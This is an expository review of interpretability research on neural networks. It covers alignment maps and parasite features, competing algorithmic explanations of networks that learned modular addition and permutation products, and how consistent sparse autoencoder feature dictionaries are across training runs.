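The best evidence for judging maps by how well they generalise comes from an extra experiment by Sutter and colleagues. In their main experiments on name completion, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When they tested on names that were not in the training data, their non-linear maps no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly, and the linear map scored reasonably well.

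Changing the names removed the most embarrassing result, the match between the algorithm and a network with random weights. The experiment also suggests that how well a map works on new inputs matters more than whether it is linear. New names separated a trained model from an untrained one, but Sutter and colleagues tested only one algorithm, so they didn't show that new names would also separate two rival algorithms for the same trained model.

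For a different kind of evidence, Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables in language models and then predicted how the models would behave on variants of a task. For example, a model might have to decide whether a price lies between two numbers, where one version gives the price in Canadian dollars and another in Turkish lira. Knowing whether the model had fitted the new input to its existing algorithm helped to predict whether it would answer correctly, including in cases where other methods of prediction could fail. This supports the claim that we learn something new about a model by locating a variable well. Huang and colleagues used only linear maps, so we can't learn from their results whether predictions based on a more flexible map would have been worse.

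These two kinds of evidence test different things. A map generalises if swaps on new inputs still have the effects the algorithm predicts. A description predicts behaviour if we can use it to work out what the network will do on new inputs when nobody intervenes. An analyst needs to check both, because a map can generalise even when the description fails to predict the network's behaviour.

### Linear maps that find spurious variables

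*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show how that can happen even with a rotation. It starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that "the key" leads to "is" and "the keys" leads to "are". It then adds one neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. The new neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect any output, and the model behaves exactly as before.

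Let g be the value of the gender neuron and n the activation along a direction that controls the verb, with negative values producing "is" and positive values "are". Rotating these two axes by 45 degrees gives:

u = (n + g) / √2

w = (n − g) / √2

Suppose that every subject is singular, with n = −0.5. If we swap u from a source into a base and rotate back, the base's new value of n is:

n = −0.5 + (g in the source − g in the base) / 2

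Swapping u from "the woman" into "the man" gives −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the verb becomes "are". Swapping it from "the man" into "the woman" gives −1.5, so the verb is "is". This happens because the rotation has connected a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. The paper calls such a combination a parasite feature. An analyst who tried only these swaps would wrongly conclude that the model uses the subject's gender to choose a singular or plural verb.

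Testing new nouns wouldn't necessarily expose the false algorithm. If the gender neuron works for every noun, swaps between "the uncle" and "the aunt" will have the same effects as swaps between "the man" and "the woman". But the false algorithm wrongly predicts that the model will write "the woman are" in ordinary runs. Swapping u between two sentences about women reveals the same error, because g doesn't change and the verb remains "is". In this simple case, the tests must include ordinary runs and swaps between similar inputs. A false algorithm that agreed with the model's ordinary outputs would still pass these tests.

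The problem also arises outside invented networks. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues report finding such combinations in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that high IIA is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient, even when the maps are linear.

Their argument resembles an earlier warning by Makelov and colleagues (2024) about "interpretability illusions," in which an intervention activates a direction that is dormant when the model runs normally. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a direction isn't necessarily a fault. Their reply is less convincing for parasite features, because the steering direction is already active in the model and the combination joins two different concepts.

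Research on recovering causal variables from data offers one test of whether a learned block keeps its meaning. A variable has block identifiability if its value and the learned block's value determine each other, so that the block contains all the information about the variable and nothing else. In the AND network, z₁ passes this test for the first input, but the coordinates in the proof of Theorem 1 fail it because each one identifies the entire input.

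The parasite feature can meet the standard on one set of inputs and fail it on another. If all the subjects are singular, u has one value for men and another for women, so it corresponds exactly to gender. If we add plural subjects with n = 0.5, u takes four values, one for each combination of gender and number. We can therefore detect that the block mixes gender and number by testing inputs on which they vary independently.

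A network may not use a block even if the block contains exactly the right information. The gender neuron matches gender on every input, but no output depends on it. In the thought experiment, we can discover this by changing only that neuron and seeing that the verb stays the same. But in a real model, a direction that distinguishes the inputs will rarely have no effect at all, and the paper that presents the thought experiment acknowledges that it is difficult to define when two directions in a deep network operate independently.

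## Networks that learned modular addition and permutation products

Research on alignment maps is about whether one network runs a given algorithm. Researchers also want to know whether two networks run the same algorithm, because an explanation of one would then apply to the other. The answer often depends on how detailed the description is. Networks trained on modular addition are a well-studied example. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers described them as using one algorithm, then at least two, then one again.

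### Adding numbers by adding angles

In modular addition, numbers start again from 0 when they reach a fixed size, as hours do on a clock. With a size of 12, 8 + 7 is 3. One way to get this result is to give each number an angle and add the angles. If each unit is 30 degrees, 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. They add up to 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, the position of 3.

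Other angles work too. If each unit is worth 150 degrees, counting from 0 to 12 goes round the circle five times, so the frequency is 5. Then 8 is at 120 degrees and 7 is at 330, and their sum is again 450 degrees, or 90. That is still the position of 3, since three steps of 150 degrees also make 450.

A network can store an angle as a point on a circle, using its cosine and sine as coordinates. With 30 degrees per unit, 8 is the point (−0.5, −0.866) and 7 is the point (−0.866, −0.5). Two formulas from school trigonometry add the angles x and y:

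cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees, so the answer is 3. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's point and (0, 1). The right answer gets 1 and every other answer gets less.

Neel Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small transformer trained to add modulo 113 used this procedure at several frequencies at once. They were studying grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right.

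### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the clock and found that similar networks can learn a different one. The clock requires multiplying a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. A transformer's attention makes this possible because the weight it gives to one number can depend on the other. Zhong and colleagues trained two networks to add modulo 59, one with standard attention and one with constant attention, which always mixes the two numbers in the same proportions.

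The network with constant attention used a procedure called the pizza, which starts from the midpoint between the two points. For 8 and 7 on the twelve-hour dial, the midpoint is (−0.683, −0.683), at 225 degrees. For 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, the midpoint is at 45 degrees, on the opposite side of the centre. All pairs that add up to 3 have midpoints on the line through these two midpoints, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line a midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easier than products for this kind of network to compute.

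The procedure fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. We can see the same weakness in the formulas for the score of a possible answer c, where w is the angle for one unit:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is 1 when a and b are equal and 0 when they are opposite. It is never negative, so both formulas rank the same answer first unless the factor is 0. The two procedures therefore compute almost the same function if we keep only the top-ranked answer, but different functions if we keep the exact scores.

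Zhong and colleagues used several tests to tell the procedures apart:

| Measurement | Constant attention (pizza) | Standard attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of small changes to the first and second inputs | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Variation in the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy when only three circles remain | 91.4% | 100% |

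The pizza procedure averages the two inputs, so changing either one has the same effect. Its score for the correct answer should depend mainly on a − b, which explains the low value in the second row. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every answer wrong for certain values of a − b. The full network avoids this problem by using several frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. With each circle isolated in turn, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

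Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention between constant and standard, and these switched sharply from one procedure to the other. Some networks contained several imperfect pizzas, and others used more complicated procedures. For the measure in the second row of the table, they treat values below 0.4 as typical of a pizza and values above it as typical of a clock, so the name for a borderline network depends on the cutoff.

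### A more abstract algorithm for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm. They base the algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Since 12 is 3 × 4, for example, we can find 8 + 7 modulo 12 from two easier sums. The total leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3, so the answer is 0, 3, 6 or 9. It leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so the answer is 3, 7 or 11. Only 3 is in both lists, which mathematicians call cosets.

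This doesn't work for 59, which is prime, so McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as a run of neighbours on one of the network's circles. On the pizza network's circle with frequency 17, the neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52, and a run centred on 0 is 45, 52, 0, 7, 14. On the circle with frequency 3, a similar run is 19, 39, 0, 20, 40. If the network has narrowed the answer down to both runs, the answer must be 0, the only number they share.

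They call the algorithm the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. It takes a few frequencies, uses each to favour a run of possible answers, and adds up the results. It doesn't specify how the network calculates each run, much as a graph search algorithm doesn't specify how a programmer stores the list of nodes to visit.

The account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. From McCracken and colleagues' formula, we can calculate that six random frequencies are enough for addition modulo 59 if we want a 95% chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every other by at least a tenth of the maximum score. For addition modulo 5,900, nine are enough. They found that the number of frequencies in trained clocks, pizzas and simpler networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. In most of the settings they tried, they could also replace first-layer neurons with simple waves,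 one for each input, without reducing accuracy. In deeper transformers, the later layers needed more complicated waves.

However, the definition of an approximate coset is very permissive. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to learn the exact theorem when the modulus has factors. But the networks often learned only one frequency that fitted the factors, alongside others that didn't, and both sorts of neuron behaved alike, so the researchers loosened the definition. They acknowledge that any neuron shaped like a wave satisfies it. The account still excludes some networks, such as one that memorises a table, but saying that clocks and pizzas both use approximate cosets adds little to saying that both use waves of several frequencies. McCracken and colleagues place the result at Marr's computational level, but it specifies intermediate steps, so it is better described as a coarse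 algorithm.

This coarse account allows for a real difference between the clock and the pizza, but Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that networks with standard attention don't learn the clock in practice. They looked at the values entering the first layer of neurons after attention, grouping the neurons by frequency. If the network had added the angles, the values should form a circle. Instead they formed a filled disc, as midpoints do, in networks with either kind of attention, even in the trained clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Across hundreds of trained networks, the neurons' preferred inputs had nearly the same distribution for both kinds of attention.

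This is a disagreement about one network at one level of detail, so measurements can settle it, and using the original clock network makes the new evidence strong. But the two networks still differed on Zhong and colleagues' measures, so a shared shape in the first layer doesn't make them alike in every respect:

| Detail that the description keeps | Do the clock and pizza networks match? |
|---|---|
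| Top-ranked answer | Yes |
| How the correct answer's score varies with a − b | No |
| How each frequency combines the two inputs | No, according to Zhong and colleagues; yes, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Several frequencies that together narrow down the answer | Yes |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also had to decide how finely to classify a third kind of network, which receives the two inputs side by side instead of mixed together. This network keeps the two positions on the circle separate, so its values form a torus, the surface of a ring. The researchers put the torus and the disc in one class because adding the two positions turns the torus into the disc. An analyst studying how much information the first layer keeps would have good reason to separate them, since the torus keeps both inputs but the disc keeps only their sum.

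### Multiplying permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and carrying out two in a row gives another permutation, called their product. Unlike a sum, the product can depend on the order. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes the learning task as completing a multiplication table. The network trains on a random 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs and has to predict the product for the other 8,640.

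In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explain these networks using group representations. A group is a set with a multiplication table that obeys certain rules, and the 120 permutations form one. A group representation assigns a matrix, a square grid of numbers, to each member of the group, so that multiplying the matrices of two members gives the matrix of their product. The simplest useful representation for permutations has a single number in each matrix, which is 1 if the permutation consists of an even number of swaps and −1 if it consists of an odd number. Two odd permutations combine to make an even one, just as −1 × −1 = 1. This representation doesn't distinguish all 120 permutations, but the standard representation does, using matrices with four rows and four columns.

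In their account, the network looks up the matrices for the two inputs and multiplies them. To score each possible answer, it multiplies the result by the inverse of that answer's matrix and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. In the standard representation, this total is the number of objects that the combined permutation leaves in place, minus one. The inverse of the right answer's matrix cancels the product, which leaves all five objects in place, so the right answer scores 4. With a wrong answer, at least two objects move, so it scores 2 or less. Adding angles is a special case of this procedure, because matrices can also describe rotations of a circle.

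Chughtai and colleagues tested this account on a network with 128 neurons in its hidden layer. The swap-based and standard representations together explained 84.8% of the variation in its output scores. Seven neurons dealt only with the swap-based representation, 119 only with the standard one, and two were always off. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the product's standard matrix raised the network's loss, a measure of error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that matched the separate inputs made no difference.

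"A Toy Model of Universality" reports that networks trained on seven groups all learned the same general procedure, but networks with identical training data often learned different representations. The paper treats the shared procedure as evidence for weak universality and the varying representations as evidence against strong universality. Whether two of these networks "learned the same thing" therefore depends on whether the description includes their representations.

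In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same kind of network and concluded that it uses a different algorithm, based on cosets. For example, suppose there are five cards in five places. The first permutation moves the card in place 1 to place 3, and the second moves the card in place 3 to place 4. Their product therefore moves the card in place 1 to place 4. Of the 120 permutations, the 24 that move the card in place 1 to place 4 form a coset.

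One neuron can check for this coset. It receives two numbers, one that depends only on where the first permutation sends the card from place 1 and one that depends only on which place the second permutation uses to fill place 4. If both are place 3, the numbers cancel and the neuron stays off. If the places differ, the numbers needn't cancel, and an active neuron favours answers outside the coset. Together, many neurons that check for different cosets can identify the product. Stander and colleagues tested this with interventions on the network and describe their account as a complete explanation of networks that multiply permutations of five or six objects. McCracken and colleagues cite that account as support for their conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group, although their own experiments cover only modular addition.

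Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both descriptions are true of the neurons' weights but incomplete. To picture the case of four objects, we can place them at the corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Every permutation of the corners is then a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron, described by a three-by-three matrix. These matrices form a group representation. The permutations that take one chosen corner to another form a coset. Five objects can be placed at five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

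Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights for one input come from such an arrangement exactly when they meet both the condition from Chughtai and colleagues and the one from Stander and colleagues. The two groups had therefore noticed different properties of the same weights. Neither account made clear how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues didn't explain how the neurons multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues didn't specify which of many possible weights would make the cosets lead to the right answer. In Wu and colleagues' account, every pair of points in the arrangement has a neuron, and the neurons' combined output is highest for the correct product.

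This account also explains why networks learn one representation of the permutations of five objects much more often than another whose matrices are the same size. The smallest suitable arrangement for the frequently learned representation has five points and requires 25 neurons, while the smallest for the rarely learned one has ten points and requires 100.

### Comparing explanations by what they prove

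Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account can't be right, and the effects were in the same direction as in the original experiments. They therefore proposed a stricter test, under which a good explanation should let us guarantee a network's accuracy in less time than it takes to test every input.

Their program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair of inputs, it calculates the idealised network's lead, which is how far its score for the correct answer exceeds the others. It then calculates the most by which the real network's lead could be smaller. If the lead is 5 and the possible loss is 3, the real network must be right, but if the possible loss is 6, the program can't guarantee anything about that pair. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pairs for which the lead is larger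 than the possible loss.

Wu and colleagues tested 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. Trying every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were fully accurate. The coset account gave no guarantee above 0% accuracy for any network. Using their own account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and close to zero for about half. Many of the failures came from networks that visibly departed from the account, for instance because some pairs of points had no neuron. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Wu and colleagues also failed to get a useful guarantee from the group-representation account alone.

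A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the program checks the idealised network against the real weights. A bad explanation only lowers the guarantee. A high guarantee is therefore much better evidence than a high score from a flexible alignment map.

A low guarantee is harder to interpret. All 100 networks had the coset property that Stander and colleagues described, yet the coset account gave a guarantee of zero for every one. Wu and colleagues accept that their program may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions about what that account leaves open, and that turning an informal explanation into a proof involves judgement. The zeros show only that they couldn't derive a guarantee from cosets alone.

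The test also favours one purpose, certifying that a network gives correct answers, though we can calculate how well an explanation serves that purpose. Only details that limit the worst possible error improve an explanation's score, even if we want other things from the explanation. For example, the comparison between 25 and 100 neurons helps explain why networks tend to learn one representation over another, but it adds nothing to the guarantee for a trained network. The test also can't distinguish between two explanations that lead to the same idealised network under different labels, as AND and OR do for the two-voltage gate.

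### Testing for a shared interpretation without naming it

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks share an interpretation without first specifying it, whereas Wu and colleagues had to spell out an explanation before they could test it. Sun and Toneva's principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They compare families of networks because, as Méloux and colleagues showed with XOR, many interpretations can fit a single network.

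To sample a family, Sun and Toneva start with one network and change parts that don't contribute to the behaviour, which should leave its interpretation the same. They then check whether the original network's internal values are closer to those of its variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of values are close if a linear transformation can turn each into the other with little error. If the networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer only about half the time. Their score, congruity, is 1 when the variant is closer exactly half the time and 0 when it is always closer.

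Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected sequence, and two detect duplicates by counting. They turned each algorithm into a transformer and generated 100 variants of it, which made 600 networks, all at least 96% accurate.

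Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. So the measure separated all six algorithms and also reflected the broader division into sorting and counting. Whether the four sorting algorithms count as the same depends on whether the analyst cares only about that division or also about how the sorting works.

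Sun and Toneva then compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on the name-completion task. Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task, while Pythia models of different sizes share another. Congruity was consistent with those findings, averaging 0.13 between the two families, 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. However, two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only suggest a reason.

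The method still requires some interpretability work. To make variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts lay outside the circuit, which they took from the earlier studies. They also made only ten variants of each model, a tiny sample of all the networks that could implement its interpretation. And the scores aren't comparable between tasks. In another experiment, GPT-2's next-token prediction had a congruity of 0.48 with its identification of parts of speech. That is higher than the average between two sorting algorithms, although few people would say that predicting text and labelling parts of speech are more alike than two ways of sorting a list.

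Sun and Toneva define equivalence relative to a level of abstraction, meaning a choice of which variables an interpretation contains. If an interpretation includes every variable in a network's circuit and allows only one way of matching them, only networks that compute the same internal values implement it, so almost no two networks are equivalent. If the output is the only variable, every network that gives the right outputs implements the interpretation, so a network that sorts is equivalent to one that counts. Sun and Toneva point out that the theorem of Sutter and colleagues leads to a similar result for more detailed interpretations if we allow every alignment map. The question of whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore has a useful answer only after we choose the variables and the permitted maps.

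For modular addition, an interpretation might include the value that each frequency produces by combining the two inputs. The clock and pizza procedures then differ, because the clock procedure produces a point on the circle and the pizza procedure produces a point inside it. If the interpretation includes only which answers each frequency favours, the two procedures can count as equivalent.

The level also limits what we can learn about one network by studying another. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could explain a large model by studying a small one with the same interpretation, for example by studying the Pythia model with 160 million parameters to explain the one with 2.8 billion. But the earlier research on Pythia found that larger models' circuits contain more components even when the interpretation stays the same. Studying the smaller model could show which steps the two share,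 but researchers would still have to examine the larger one to find which of its components carry out those steps.

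## Feature dictionaries that divide one language model differently

Sun and Toneva could compare two networks only after someone had chosen an interpretation's variables. Nobody has a ready list of variables for a large language model, and single neurons rarely correspond to one variable each. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network, to propose variables. It learns a dictionary, a long list of directions in activation space, and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of those directions. Researchers call the directions features and read the texts that activate each one to work out what it represents. Two dictionaries for the same model can contain different features, so it is doubtful that either lists the variables the model uses.

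### Rewriting activations as a short sum

Let x be a model's activations at one layer for one token. The sparse autoencoder computes a strength for every feature, then adds up the features' directions in proportion to their strengths:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here f is the list of strengths, and each column of W₂ is one feature's direction. The function σ stops strengths from falling below zero and leaves most of them at exactly zero. The result, x̂, should be close to x, so training reduces this loss:

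loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared distance between x and x̂. The second is a penalty that grows with the number of active features or with their total strength, and λ sets its weight. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. Researchers have to choose the size of the dictionary and, through λ or k, how few features should be active at once, because the language model doesn't determine either.

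Both choices can change which features appear. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features, one for each colour and each shape, represents a blue square with two active features, while a dictionary of nine, one for each combination, uses only one.

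Suppose that blue has the direction (1, 0), square has the direction (0, 1), and the loss includes a penalty of λ for each active feature. A blue square produces the activations (1, 1). A dictionary with separate features for blue and square can reproduce these exactly, and so can one with a single feature for blue squares, but the loss is 2λ for the first and λ for the second. Training therefore favours the nine combinations of colour and shape if the dictionary has room for them, although they contain no new information about the network.

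Now suppose the network can represent the colour more strongly than the shape, as in (2, 1). A single "blue square" direction can get no closer than (1.5, 1.5), which has a squared error of 0.5. The combined feature then has a loss of 0.5 + λ, compared with 2λ for the separate ones, so its loss is lower only if λ is above 0.5.

### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature breaks down into smaller ones. To test for completeness, they trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. A feature that reduced the smaller dictionary's error supplied information the dictionary lacked, while one that increased the error carried information similar to what was already there.

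A feature's cosine similarity to its nearest counterpart predicted fairly well which of these would happen. Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Leask and colleagues compared the dictionary of 1,536 features with the one of 768 and found 657 features in the larger dictionary whose similarity to every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%.

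"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether features are atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary, instead of on GPT-2's activations. The second autoencoder represented each direction as a sum of about four entries from a list of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein became a sum of entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the entries for one feature, a language model picked that feature out of five candidates 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The entries also resembled the features of a dictionary of about the same size trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

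The second autoencoder reproduced only 55% of the variation in the directions, so its sums leave out much of what distinguishes one feature from another. Researchers also had to choose its size and sparsity. Even a perfect decomposition wouldn't show that GPT-2 uses the Einstein direction as a combination of features, since a later layer could respond to the whole direction. The evidence for incompleteness is stronger, because the added features measurably improved the reconstruction.

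### Different starting points

Training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, changing only the seed. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both. Because the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, they paired the features one to one to maximize the average similarity. They did this once with the directions in W₂ and once with the corresponding weights in W₁. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

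Only 42% of the features were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%. With nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in one dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries. Some of these features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a universal list of the features a model uses.

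The overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as more features could be active at once, but it rose with longer training. It was higher for autoencoders trained with a penalty on the total strength of their active features than for TopK autoencoders. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues, who used such a penalty and mostly smaller dictionaries, found that 94% of features had a close counterpart in another dictionary of the same size.

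Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have been too pessimistic about consistency across runs and should treat it as a goal. They also pair features one to one, but report the average similarity of the pairs. Their TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model scored 0.80, and about 83% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58. For each type of autoencoder, they used the settings that gave the highest consistency, so the score shows what careful tuning can achieve. Paulo and Belrose used a larger dictionary and a stricter measure, so their lower figures don't contradict this score.

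Common features were more consistent than rare ones, with average similarity rising from 0.51 for the features active least often to 0.96 for those active most often. Features with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of automatically written descriptions of paired features from 1 to 10, the closest pairs averaged 8.3 and the most distant 1.7.

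Song and colleagues also use a theorem about when a dictionary is unique. It applies to two dictionaries that exactly reproduce the same activations, using at most k active features for each. If neither dictionary can produce the same activation from two different sets of feature strengths with at most k active features, and the data contain enough combinations of features, then the dictionaries can differ only in the order and scaling of their entries. Real dictionaries always leave some error, so the theorem explains why consistency is possible but does not guarantee it.

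Experiments on artificial data with known true features show that two runs can produce different dictionaries without either being wrong. When a dictionary had 160 entries for 80 true features, it matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but dictionaries from two runs matched each other with a similarity of only 0.77. Several entries could match one true feature about equally well, and each run used the spare entries differently.

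Newer studies have measured how often individual features return. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. They call a feature stable if it has a counterpart in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it has one in at most 5%. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared three runs on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and required a counterpart in both other runs. The studies define agreement in different ways:

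| Study | Model and dictionary size | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, equal sizes | Features with similarity above 0.7 to some feature in the other dictionary | 94% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 | Features with the same close partner in both pairings | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | Features with the same close partner in both pairings | 30% |
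| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, 16,384 | Average similarity of paired features | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Features that return in at least 95% of runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 8,192 | Features that return in both other runs | 64% |

Two features with a similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart. Such a match is unlikely to arise by chance, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. When Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random, none of its features reached a similarity of 0.7 with any feature in the other. Features that matched across real runs were also active on largely the same tokens.

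Lim and colleagues found that the share of stable features fell from 64% with 64 features active at once to 56% with 128 and only 3% with 256. Most features in the dictionary with 256 active at once were almost never active, but even among the others only about 16% were stable.

Researchers can make dictionaries more stable by accepting worse reconstructions. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, dictionaries trained with a penalty on total strength had 81% stable features and 0.3% unstable ones, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK at a similar sparsity. But they reproduced 83% of the variation in the activations, while TopK reproduced 89%. Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with TopK among the most consistent, so the ranking seems to depend on the settings and the measure.

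High consistency wouldn't show that the features are atomic. In the example with coloured shapes, every run could learn the same nine combinations. The dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained agreed closely with others of the same size but differed across sizes.

### Whether the dictionaries conflict

Many of these differences are in how finely the dictionaries divide the activations or how much they cover. "Blue square" and "blue plus square" describe the same activations, and we can translate between them. A dictionary without a "make sure" feature is less complete than one that has it, but the two don't contradict each other unless someone claims that the first lists every feature. So not all of the 58% of features that Paulo and Belrose's two Pythia dictionaries didn't share are conflicts, just as not all of the 45,000 explanations of the XOR network conflicted.

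Gerasimov and colleagues found another reason for the differences. Individual unstable features from one run rarely reappeared in another, but the unstable features from different runs filled much the same region of activation space, which had fewer effective dimensions than the region filled by the stable ones. In the same way, we can describe one position on a map as 3 steps east and 1 step north or, with diagonal axes, as 2 steps of (1, 1) and 1 step of (1, −1). Both descriptions are correct, and the position alone gives no reason to prefer either pair of axes.

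To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Different runs found the other 80 almost perfectly every time. They found the plane too, but found the 20 features in it only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a choice of axes can produce unstable features, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

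Two sets of axes conflict if each is claimed to contain the specific directions that the model's later layers respond to. We could test that claim by changing the activations along one direction at a time, as in the swaps with linear alignment maps. For unstable features, such tests may find little effect. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, and removing the unstable ones still had much less effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features also mentioned fragments of words far more often. So, at least for one layer of GPT-2, the features that vary most between runs seem to affect the model least.

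### Is there a fixed stock of features?

Paulo and Belrose note that many researchers hoped to list every feature in a model, which might let them check, for instance, that it will never lie. That hope depends on the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a model's whole computation works on features stored as directions, and that each of these features stands for a concept people can understand. If both claims are true, a large enough dictionary would be a complete description of the model.

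There is good evidence for the weaker claim that models store some properties as directions. The Othello network, for example, has directions for a player's own discs and the opponent's. Sceptics, including some who work on sparse autoencoders, doubt that this extends to everything a model does. They point out that concepts have no obvious smallest unit. A model might have a feature for dogs, one for greyhounds or both, and a big enough dictionary could give every text in the data its own entry. Even a real feature might mean nothing on its own. For example, a variable that counts how often a program has repeated a step is essential to the program but corresponds to nothing in the input or output.

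Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation raises a more basic objection. A chess program might choose a move because a long search through possible continuations favoured it. The program acts on good reasons, but it may not store them in any internal value. A model could likewise know how a knight moves, or pursue a goal, through many separate habits rather than a single feature. Even a complete dictionary would then contain no feature for the goal.

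Defenders can drop the requirement that people understand every feature and keep the claim that models compute with directions. This version is more plausible but harder to test, because a failed search could mean either that the features don't exist or that nobody understands them. Evidence against it would be a mechanism that helps the model predict text but doesn't break down into separate directions. One candidate is a group of GPT-2 features, mentioned by Leask and colleagues, whose activations for the names of weekdays form a circle. Defenders could reply that some features have more than one dimension, but each such change makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

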